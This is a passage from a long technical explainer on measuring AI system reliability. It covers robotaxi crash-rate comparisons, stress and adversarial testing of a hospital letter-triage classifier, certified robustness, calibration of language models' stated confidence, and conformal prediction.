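| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would have reported | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

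The first comparison is unfair because it compares every Waymo incident, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. The other two differ only in how they treat the doubtful cases, and 88% lies well outside the interval. Teoh and colleagues chose the definition less favourable to Waymo. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal data and found them for 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybe" ones and 16% of the rest, so the judgements were at least consistent.

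NHTSA raised its reporting threshold for property damage in June 2025, so a later drop in reports might not mean the cars had improved.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes in about 560,000 miles. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2 crashes, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 87% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's own data now cover 21 million miles in Austin and show 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark there.

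Both studies count crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hit a stationary Waymo car, so they do not measure mistakes by the driving software. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault, in which a front wheel came off, was arguably a mechanical failure. Counting every crash avoids arguments about blame, but it misses failures that hurt nobody. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco junctions during a power cut, and a recall over cars that drove past stopped school buses.

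### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes after about 127 million miles but were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, points out that this is a higher rate of deaths per mile than that of average American drivers, who drive about 80 million miles for each death.

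At that rate, human drivers would have had 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles. With two fatal crashes, Waymo's true rate could be from 85% lower than the human rate to four and a half times as high. The comparison also mixes two kinds of rate. When two human drivers collide and someone dies, the national rate counts one death against the miles of both cars, whereas a death in a collision between a Waymo car and a human driver counts against Waymo's miles alone.

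Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison because they cover every driver involved in a fatal crash on non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities. At the rate in those data, human drivers would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's two crashes are 26% more than expected from Raifman's benchmark and 29% fewer than expected from Teoh's, but neither figure is good evidence that Waymo is more or less safe than human drivers.

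Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in their 50 million miles, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same result. Kalra and Paddock's target of 275 million miles doesn't help here because it applies only to a fleet with no deaths. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles.

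### Disputes over the human benchmark

Waymo uses an estimate that about 32% of crashes that injure someone are never reported to police, and raises its human benchmark for injury crashes accordingly. Without this correction, the 1,024 expected crashes would be about 700, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The correction therefore affects the result more than sampling error does, yet it has no margin of error of its own. It is also a national figure that may not fit Waymo's cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

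Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo. The study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers.

Another dispute is over which roads to compare. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that it is unfair to compare Waymo with ordinary driving because its cars have mostly used streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Waymo and Teoh and colleagues both exclude freeways from their figures for human drivers, which partly answers his objection. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the areas where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile.

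That weighting helps to explain a large gap between the two benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues, who used the whole urban area and did not correct for under-reporting, found 1.27. Waymo's weighting seems reasonable, but even compared with Teoh and colleagues' human rates, Waymo's injury rates are 47% to 63% lower in the four cities they studied. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its figures include minor injuries that the police might never have heard about. It suggests that Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate on either benchmark, although the size of the reduction depends on which is used. Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day.

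Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that among crashes serious enough to compare with police records, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raised the first figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag comparison is a good answer, since it also shows 82% fewer crashes.

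Critics have also objected that Waymo controls much of the data. In January 2026 Liu said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of driverless-car safety. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who could not think of any obvious data that Waymo should have released but hadn't, though he agreed that outside analysis would be better. The IIHS has since provided some outside analysis, but it still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage threefold to hide a crash rate equal to that of human drivers.

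Jang offers a check that doesn't use mileage, so errors in mileage can't affect it. In a rear-end crash, one car strikes and the other is struck, so the two roles balance across human drivers. For driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio of striking to being struck was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars could contribute to this low ratio by causing other drivers to hit them more often.

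IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's results can't substitute for those rates. A comment on Koopman's website says that Waymo's claims are overstated and wouldn't apply to other companies even if they were true. Teoh and colleagues agree that the claims don't apply to other companies.

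Some critics want driverless taxis compared with professional drivers rather than average ones. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argued that driverless taxis will replace professional drivers, who are safer than average. Open Plans, a campaign group, and researchers at Hunter College calculated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, gives the counts as 3 crashes for Waymo and 16 for the city's for-hire cars. Because Waymo had only three crashes, the ratio could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4, even if the New York figure were exact.

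The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record "encouraging" but still asks for a comparison with professional drivers. The request is sensible, but Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and miles driven for such drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

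### When events vary more than chance allows

The Poisson intervals assume a steady rate, which makes the variance of a count equal to its average. Real counts often vary more than this, for example when a fleet moves to harder routes for a month or when one fault causes several failures. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion. Ignoring it makes the intervals too narrow, as ignoring the similarity between letters from the same practice did.

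Pan and colleagues found overdispersion in the Californian records of disengagements from autonomous mode. They assumed that a company's average count in month *t* was

exp(*α* + *βt*) × miles driven that month

where *β* is roughly the proportional change in disengagements per mile from one month to the next. Waymo's *β* was −0.021, an apparent improvement of about 2% a month. Its standard error was 0.011, so the improvement was borderline to begin with.

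To measure the extra variation, they took each month's squared difference between the actual and predicted counts and divided it by the predicted count. They added the results and divided by the number of months minus two, because they had estimated two quantities. The answer should be close to 1 if the Poisson assumption holds, but for Waymo it was 2.03. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 raises it to 0.016, which puts the improvement only 1.3 standard errors from zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's record justified further monitoring but not a claim of progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI, about 7% and 14% a month, remained significant after the same correction.

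The correction widens the interval but doesn't explain why some months were worse. The same correction would matter much less for the IIHS result. If the variance in Waymo's crash counts were also twice what the Poisson distribution implies, the interval for its 68% reduction would widen from 60–75% to about 55–77%.

### Records that leave out details

An assessor can also misread a complete record if companies fill in the forms differently. Jang found several examples in the federal crash data. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering for "none" alone returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is a poor sign of severity, because companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage.

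The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model identified only 7 of these crashes from the descriptions. The model also labelled almost half of the crashes for which the data listed a police agency as "not reportable", because the descriptions didn't mention the police.

In an August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad examine logs that record each failure but not its type. Their example is a monitor in a driverless car that checks each planned manoeuvre and can fail by blocking a safe one or allowing a dangerous one. Missing details may not always make the result more cautious, even though the assessor uses conservative Bayesian inference.

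The missing details make no difference until the monitor fails, but after one failure they can greatly change how much more evidence an assessor needs. In one scenario, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 900 billion correct decisions, and then the monitor fails once. An assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain that confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't.

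This is because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two mistakes, such as allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. A single case of that mistake would then be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the log records only "one failure", the assessor can't tell whether the monitor allowed a dangerous manoeuvre or intervened needlessly. If the assessor also can't rule out that a good monitor never allows a dangerous manoeuvre, no number of later successes is enough to restore confidence.

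Salako and Muhammad address this by calculating the result for every possible combination of failure types and reporting the worst. With two unexplained failures, the assessor would calculate results for two needless interventions, for two dangerous manoeuvres, and for one of each. The hospital can avoid the problem more easily by having staff record which way a mark was wrong whenever they correct one of the program's marks.

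## Testing how the system behaves when conditions change

Records of use cover only past conditions. Suppose family doctors are about to adopt a new letter template, and some practices have ageing scanners that produce faint, blurred pages. Few such letters have reached the hospital so far, so it has to make some test letters to find out how the program handles them. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data on which a system was trained or tested and the data it receives in use.

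### Variation, faults and attacks

Natural variation includes the weather a car drives through, the scanner a medical practice owns and the phrases a doctor prefers. Nobody chooses these things to make the system fail, so a tester can sample them in realistic proportions and estimate the probability that it fails.

Faults in surrounding equipment need a different test, because the input may no longer contain the right answer. Suppose a scanner sometimes pulls in two sheets at once and loses the second page. A tester could remove the second page from 200 urgent letters and check whether the program passes them to a person. If it passes on 140, marks 45 urgent and marks 15 routine, it misses those 15, or 7.5% of the total. If the scanner loses a page from one letter in 500, the fault adds about one missed letter for every 6,700 urgent letters. Testers of AI agents similarly break the agents'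 tools on purpose.

An adversary chooses inputs to make the system fail, so the tester has to search for the worst input instead of sampling typical ones. The hospital's most likely adversaries are doctors who learn which phrases in a letter get their patients seen sooner. Any of their routine letters that the system marked urgent would count toward the hospital's limit on such errors.

Pan and colleagues treat corrupted inputs, attacks and changed surroundings as forms of accelerated testing, in which engineers stress a product to make it fail sooner.

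### Why an average says nothing about an adversary

Suppose that one rewording in a million makes the program mark a particular urgent letter as routine. A test on 10,000 random rewordings has only a 1% chance of finding such a rewording, and doctors will almost never write one by chance. Someone who searches for one may find it quickly, especially with a copy of the program, because they can use its parameters to calculate which changes affect the answer most.

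Changes chosen by an attacker can affect a system much more than random changes of the same overall size. A simple image classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker raises or lowers each value so that every change moves the total in the same direction. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so the total typically moves less by a factor of √*d*, where *d* is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's changes typically move the total about 388 times as far.

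For one handwritten digit, Dong and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in 10¹⁸ random changes of a given size would fool a classifier, but a formal verification tool could not prove that no change of that size would. Training on randomly altered inputs has the same limitation. Zhao (2025) reports in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that it makes a model much better at handling random changes but gives little or no protection against changes chosen to fool the model.

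Successful attacks are also a poor guide to how a system behaves in ordinary use. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn that testers can waste effort on inputs that real users would rarely supply.

### A stress test of the referral program

The hospital first lists what could vary: the template, resolution, contrast, tilt, typeface, length of the letter and use of abbreviations. It then sets a realistic range for each. For example, a survey of practices might show that their scanners work at 100 to 300 dots per inch.

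To test the template and the resolution together, the hospital copies the text of its 1,000 urgent test letters into the new template. It then prints both versions and scans each at two resolutions. The panel doesn't have to judge the letters again, because their contents are the same, but it should check that a person can still read the lower-resolution scans.

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
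| 300 dots per inch | 12 missed (1.2%) | 15 missed (1.5%) |
| 150 dots per inch | 30 missed (3.0%) | 94 missed (9.4%) |

On its own, the poor scanner adds 18 misses and the new template adds 3. If their effects added up, the two together would produce a total of 33 misses, but they produce 94. Testing one change at a time would not have revealed this interaction. The new template might put the reason for referral in a narrow box of small type, which blurs badly on the poor scanner.

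Statisticians call a test of every combination a full factorial design. Seven factors with two settings each give 128 combinations. A well-chosen set of eight is enough to estimate each factor's separate effect, but only if the factors don't interact, and here they do. A set of 64 can also measure how the factors in each pair interact. The program can read 64,000 letters easily, but printing and scanning them would be tedious. The hospital could instead blur the images with software, after checking on a small sample that the program does about as badly on blurred images as on real poor scans.

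Two settings per factor cannot show where performance collapses, so the hospital should also change the important factors in small steps. For the new template, it might find:

| Dots per inch | 300 | 250 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters missed | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 61% |

A test that stopped at 200 would suggest a gentle decline. The hospital could scan more letters at resolutions between 150 and 200 to find where the sharp rise begins, or send every scan below 200 to a person.

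To turn these percentages into a forecast, the hospital weights them by its operational profile. If 10% of letters are poor scans and every practice adopts the new template, the expected miss rate is

0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 9.4% ≈ 2.3%

or nearly twice the original rate. This assumes that all the poor scans are at 150 dots per inch. If a few are at 100, the rate will be much higher.

### What a robustness guarantee proves

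A stress test covers only the changes that someone tries. A robustness guarantee is a mathematical proof about every change up to a certain size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, define a classifier *F* as robust at an input *x* within a radius *ε* if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

The double bars stand for distance. For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, with each value scaled between 0 and 1.

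A robust answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is correct and provably stays the same under any change to the input within the radius.

One way to guarantee that small input changes won't alter a network's answer is to build the network so that its output can't change by more than its input does. If a positive score means "urgent" and the network gives a score of 0.8, no input change smaller than 0.8 can turn the answer into "routine". Hu and colleagues build networks of this kind.

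Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the input many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy and return the most common answer. The noise follows a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation *σ*. If the classifier gives the winning answer on at least a share *p* of noisy copies, and *p* is more than half, the smoothed answer is the same everywhere within the radius

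*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a normal distribution lies. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 97.7%, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2, so the radius is 1.

The proof compares noisy copies of the original input with noisy copies of the altered input. If the alteration is small compared with the noise, the two distributions overlap heavily, so the classifier must give similar answers on both. Cohen and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, the boundary between the winning answer and the rest is flat and at right angles to the alteration. An alteration of size *s* then reduces the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/*σ*), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. In the example, an alteration of size 0.5 reduces it from 97.7% to 84%, and one of size 1 reduces it to 50%, where the answer could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved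 that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

Testers can't calculate *p* exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies and use the lower end of an exact confidence interval. The guarantee therefore holds only with a stated confidence. The sample size also limits the radius that can be guaranteed, because a test without failures can't show a failure rate of zero. If all of 10,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the 95% lower limit on *p* is about 99.97%, and the largest possible radius at *σ* = 0.5 is about 1.7. Using 100,000 copies raises that radius only to 2.0.

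All this repetition takes a lot of computing time. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, add that useful guarantees usually require training the classifier on noisy images, which can make it less accurate on clean ones. Another approach uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying the image. The cleaned images differ slightly from real ones, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) got better guarantees by making the classifier robust to that difference.

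### How small the guaranteed changes are

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues' best network at radius 1 was right on 41.0% of unaltered pictures and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%. A version trained for a radius of 0.14 was right on 57.0% of unaltered pictures and had a certified accuracy of 41.2%. An ordinary classifier that *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) used as a component was right on 81% of ImageNet pictures. Smoothing does better than Hu and colleagues' network at radius 1, with a certified accuracy of 37% in 2019 and higher figures from later methods, but its guarantees are statistical, whereas theirs are certain.

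A radius of 1 is tiny compared with most real changes. Cohen and colleagues explain that it allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness levels, the full range, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each. Brightening a whole 224-by-224 colour picture by one level out of 255 is a change of about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee even though nobody would notice it. If a scanner shifts a page of text sideways by one pixel and 40,000 pixels switch between black and white, the change is 200. Larger images can tolerate more noise and so allow a larger radius, but probably not one large enough to cover a new template, which moves every word on the page.

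Robustness guarantees are therefore useful mainly against an adversary who can make only tiny changes. They are valuable there because attackers have broken many defences that had no proof. They are almost no help in predicting how the system will handle poor scans or new templates.

### Combining robustness with the operational profile

A probability of failure has to account for both small changes around each input and how often each kind of input occurs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the two by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells. If *wᵢ* is the share of real inputs that fall in cell *i*, and *pᵢ* is the chance that the program misclassifies an input from that cell, the overall probability of misclassification is

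*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₘpₘ*

for *m* cells. The weights are the operational profile. Suppose there are three cells, with 90%, 9% and 1% of the inputs, and the program fails on 0.1%, 2% and 30% of them. The overall probability is 0.57%, and more than half of it comes from the rarest cell.

Their simplest example is a program that sorts points in a square into two classes. They assume that points from different classes are always some minimum distance apart, and estimate that distance from the data. They use the estimate to divide the square into a grid of 250 by 250 cells, each smaller than that distance. Each cell should then contain only one class, so a single labelled point gives the right answer for the whole cell.

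Zhao and colleagues find the weights by kernel density estimation, which means placing a small smooth bump on each recorded point and adding the bumps together. A cell's weight is the height of the resulting surface at its centre multiplied by its area. They then run the program on random points from each cell and count the wrong answers.

When failures are very rare, researchers use multilevel splitting instead of random sampling. This method repeatedly keeps the samples closest to failure, often the closest tenth, and generates new ones around them. If it keeps a tenth each time, it takes about nine rounds to reach a failure with a probability of one in a billion, while random sampling would take billions of tries.

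For cells with no labelled points, the method takes the program's own most common answer as correct. If a cell contains labels from both classes, the method assumes the program always fails there.

### The case studies

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on three sets of points and two sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures). Dong and colleagues later revised the method and repeated the image studies.

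| Data | Error on ordinary test | Estimate from cells | Estimate from revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.8% | 0.49% | – |
| Points, sparse data | 8.0% | 0.83% | – |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% | – |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.047% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23% | 32% |

These differences are a serious problem. The method assumes that the data represent real use, in which case the ordinary test error and the cell-based estimate should measure nearly the same thing. On the sparse points, however, they differ almost tenfold. Empty cells are a likely reason. If the program is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method treats the wrong answer as correct and counts no failures. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would explain why the gap is much smaller on the dense points.

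For MNIST, changing the method reduced the estimate by a factor of nearly 80, although the ordinary test error was the same. An assessor should therefore report such an estimate alongside the ordinary test error.

The published upper limits also look too low. For the main example, Zhao and colleagues report a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which would put the limit at about 0.88%. The published limit matches the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

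The method is more convincing as a way to compare programs. Dong and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. Its ordinary test error was 16%, compared with 8.5% for the first classifier, but its estimated probability of misclassification was 9.7%, compared with 32%. Which classifier is better depends on how often real pictures contain disturbances like those in the test. The same kind of training also helped a simulated underwater vehicle recognise objects such as pipes and gas tanks. It appeared to be excessive for a real ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs, where average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

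Dong and colleagues also tested CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. CORONET has only 11 inputs, so the method has far fewer dimensions to cover. The method's estimates agreed with those from 100,000 plain random samples.

### Where the method breaks down

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and dividing the range of each pixel into just two parts would give about 10²³⁶ cells, almost all of them empty.

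Zhao, Dong and their colleagues train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers. For the underwater vehicle, it reduces each image from 196,608 values to 8. They estimate the operational profile from the compressed images, convert a sample of them back into full images and test small changes to those images. The estimate therefore also depends on whether the compression kept everything that matters. Testing is also slow. At 6.7 seconds per cell, testing the 23,000 cells in the first CIFAR-10 study would have taken about 43 hours.

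Other assumptions are also hard to check. The revised method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each small region, that the program does better than random guessing in every region, and that choosing which regions to test is the main source of uncertainty. The assumption that nearby inputs have the same right answer seems reasonable for photographs but not for the wording of letters.

Even if all these assumptions held, a profile built from last year's letters would give almost no weight to the new template. The method measures small variations around familiar inputs, so the hospital would still need its stress test.

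### Whether altered tests predict performance in use

Recent research gives little basis for converting results on altered data into a failure rate in use. Zhao's 2025 review found no benchmark for comparing estimates of robustness to random changes, and most of the studies it covers concern image classification. The review describes how to use such estimates to support a claim about a whole system as an open research question. The CORONET comparison doesn't provide a basis for the conversion either, because it checks one way of sampling altered inputs against another. Comparing its estimates with the tool's actual mistakes on later patients would be a much stronger test.

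The hospital can check its own stress test this way. Suppose half the practices try the new template for eight weeks and send about 400 urgent letters. The stress test predicts a miss rate of 2.3%, or about 9 misses. If the panel finds 18, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true miss rate of 2.3% would produce 18 or more misses less than 1% of the time.

One possible cause is that the doctors now write differently. In the stress test, the hospital copied old letters into the new template, but a doctor given a small box may write "bleeding, please see" instead of a full paragraph. The hospital could have checked for this before the trial by asking a few doctors to write new letters in the template.

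## Estimating how far a single output can be trusted

When the referral program marks a letter routine, staff may want to know how likely that mark is to be wrong. About one in 750 letters marked routine is urgent. The overall figure of 1.2% can't be used here because it applies only to urgent letters, and staff don't yet know whether the letter is urgent.

That figure is still an average over very different letters. A neatly typed request for a hearing test is safer to leave in the pile than a faint scan that mentions weight loss. Staff can get a better estimate for a single letter from what they know about it, such as the quality of the scan, and from the program's confidence score for its mark.

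### Error rates that vary with the situation

The simplest improvement is to use a separate error rate for each kind of letter. In the stress test of the new template, the program missed 1.5% of urgent letters on good scans and 9.4% on poor ones. If one letter in ten is urgent in both groups, a letter marked routine has about a 1 in 600 chance of being urgent when the scan is good and about a 1 in 100 chance when it is poor.

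An average can hide even larger differences. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, examined a program that finds people in pictures from car cameras. It found 65% of the 24,650 people in the test pictures. It also found 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 (23%) in fog at dawn or dusk. The exact 95% interval for the fog result is 8% to 45%, so the small sample probably doesn't explain the drop, although the interval may be too narrow if some of the 22 people were in the same picture.

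The narrower the group, the fewer test cases it contains. The test included only one truck on a foggy night, and the program missed it, so the raw detection rate for that group is zero. Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which raises the estimate to one in three. Most of the cases behind that estimate are imaginary, so it is mainly useful for showing engineers where they need more pictures.

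Herd and colleagues also argue that pooling all the cases makes the overall rate look too certain. By their measure, the uncertainty is 21 times larger when they combine separate estimates for each situation. This seems too pessimistic, because if the cases are independent and drawn at random from real driving, the ordinary interval for the overall rate is correct however much the rate varies between situations. The problem with the pooled rate is that it doesn't apply to specific situations, such as driving in fog.

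### Calibration and discrimination

Many programs attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, so 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A program can have one without the other. Each of these invented programs is right on 900 of 1,000 letters:

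| Program | Stated confidence | Share actually right | Calibrated? | Discriminates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 1,000 letters | 90% | Yes | No |
| B | 99% on 800 letters, 85% on 200 | 95% and 70% | No | Yes |
| C | 95% on 800 letters, 70% on 200 | 95% and 70% | Yes | Yes |

Program A's confidence is accurate but doesn't help staff choose which letters to check, and replacing one percentage with another wouldn't change that. Program B is overconfident, but its less confident marks are wrong six times as often as the others. The hospital can correct the overconfidence by testing Program B on labelled letters and then replacing 99% with 95% and 85% with 70%, which turns it into Program C.

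AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for Program A and 0.72 for the other two.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The assessor sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps:

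ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |share right in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The ECE is zero for Programs A and C. For Program B it is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.062.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *cᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Program A scores 0.090, Program B 0.086 and Program C 0.080.

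The Brier score rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance *q* of being right and the program states *c*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *q*)*c*² = (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected score is lowest when *c* equals *q*. The remaining amount, *q*(1 − *q*), is small when the true chance is close to 0 or 1, so the score also rewards accuracy and discrimination. Program B therefore scores better than Program A, even though Program B is poorly calibrated.

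Neither ECE nor the Brier score is much use for a system that is rarely wrong. If the referral program were 100% confident every time it marked a letter routine, both scores on the routine pile would be about 0.0013, which is nearly perfect. Its confidence would still not help anyone find the one letter in 750 that is urgent.

### How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

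Users can ask a language model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested this with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Their average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. Subtracting nine points from every confidence figure wouldn't fix this, because the models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, while the true chance of being right was under 10%. Across all versions of that task, models that reason before answering had an average expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

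*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but a tie to three decimal places is weak support for this. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Google models, which is a better reason not to rely on a model because it is new.

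In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found that a model's estimates discriminated between the mathematics problems it could and could not solve, but were very poorly calibrated. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. On the 87 problems that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 9, or 10%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes the true value could be from about 0.5 to 0.9. The selection of problems probably exaggerated the overconfidence, because a list of problems chosen for looking solvable will include many that are not.

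Medical results with older models are worse. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, four systems rated their confidence at least 8 out of 10 on 88% to 94% of their wrong answers. They did the same on nearly all their right answers, so the scores hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Part of the problem may lie in how models report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside the models it studied, but the confidence they stated was almost unrelated to that signal. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that the probability a model assigns to the text of its answer gave better (lower) Brier scores than the confidence it states, though the difference was small for the best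 model, GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). A hospital using a language model should therefore treat stated confidence as a raw score and check, on its own letters, how often answers with each confidence value are correct.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a program's scores, however poor, into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version. The method is easiest to follow with more than two labels, so suppose a second program sends each letter to one of eight clinics and gives each clinic a probability. The hospital allows an error rate *a* of 10%.

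1. Hold out *n* letters that the program did not train on and whose right clinic the hospital knows. Suppose *n* is 999.
2. Score each letter as 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the right clinic. A high score means the program was badly wrong.
3. Rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up. Since 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, this is the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
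4. For a new letter, score every clinic in the same way and return each one that scores 0.85 or less. These are the clinics with a probability of at least 15%.

For a letter about chest pain, the program might assign 55% to the heart clinic, 30% to the lung clinic and little to any other, so it returns both. For a letter about a rash, it might assign 97% to the skin clinic and return only that one.

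The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 held-out letters and the new letter is equally likely. To keep the proof short, we assume that no two scores are equal.

Give the new letter the score of its right clinic, which nobody knows yet. If the hospital ranked all *n* + 1 scores together, this one would be equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions. Let *k* be the position chosen in step 3. The program returns the right clinic exactly when the new score is no higher than the *k*th smallest held-out score, which happens exactly when the new score lands in one of the first *k* positions. The chance of this is

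*k*/(*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − *a*

because *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *a*) rounded up. For the hospital, it is 900/1,000, or 90%.

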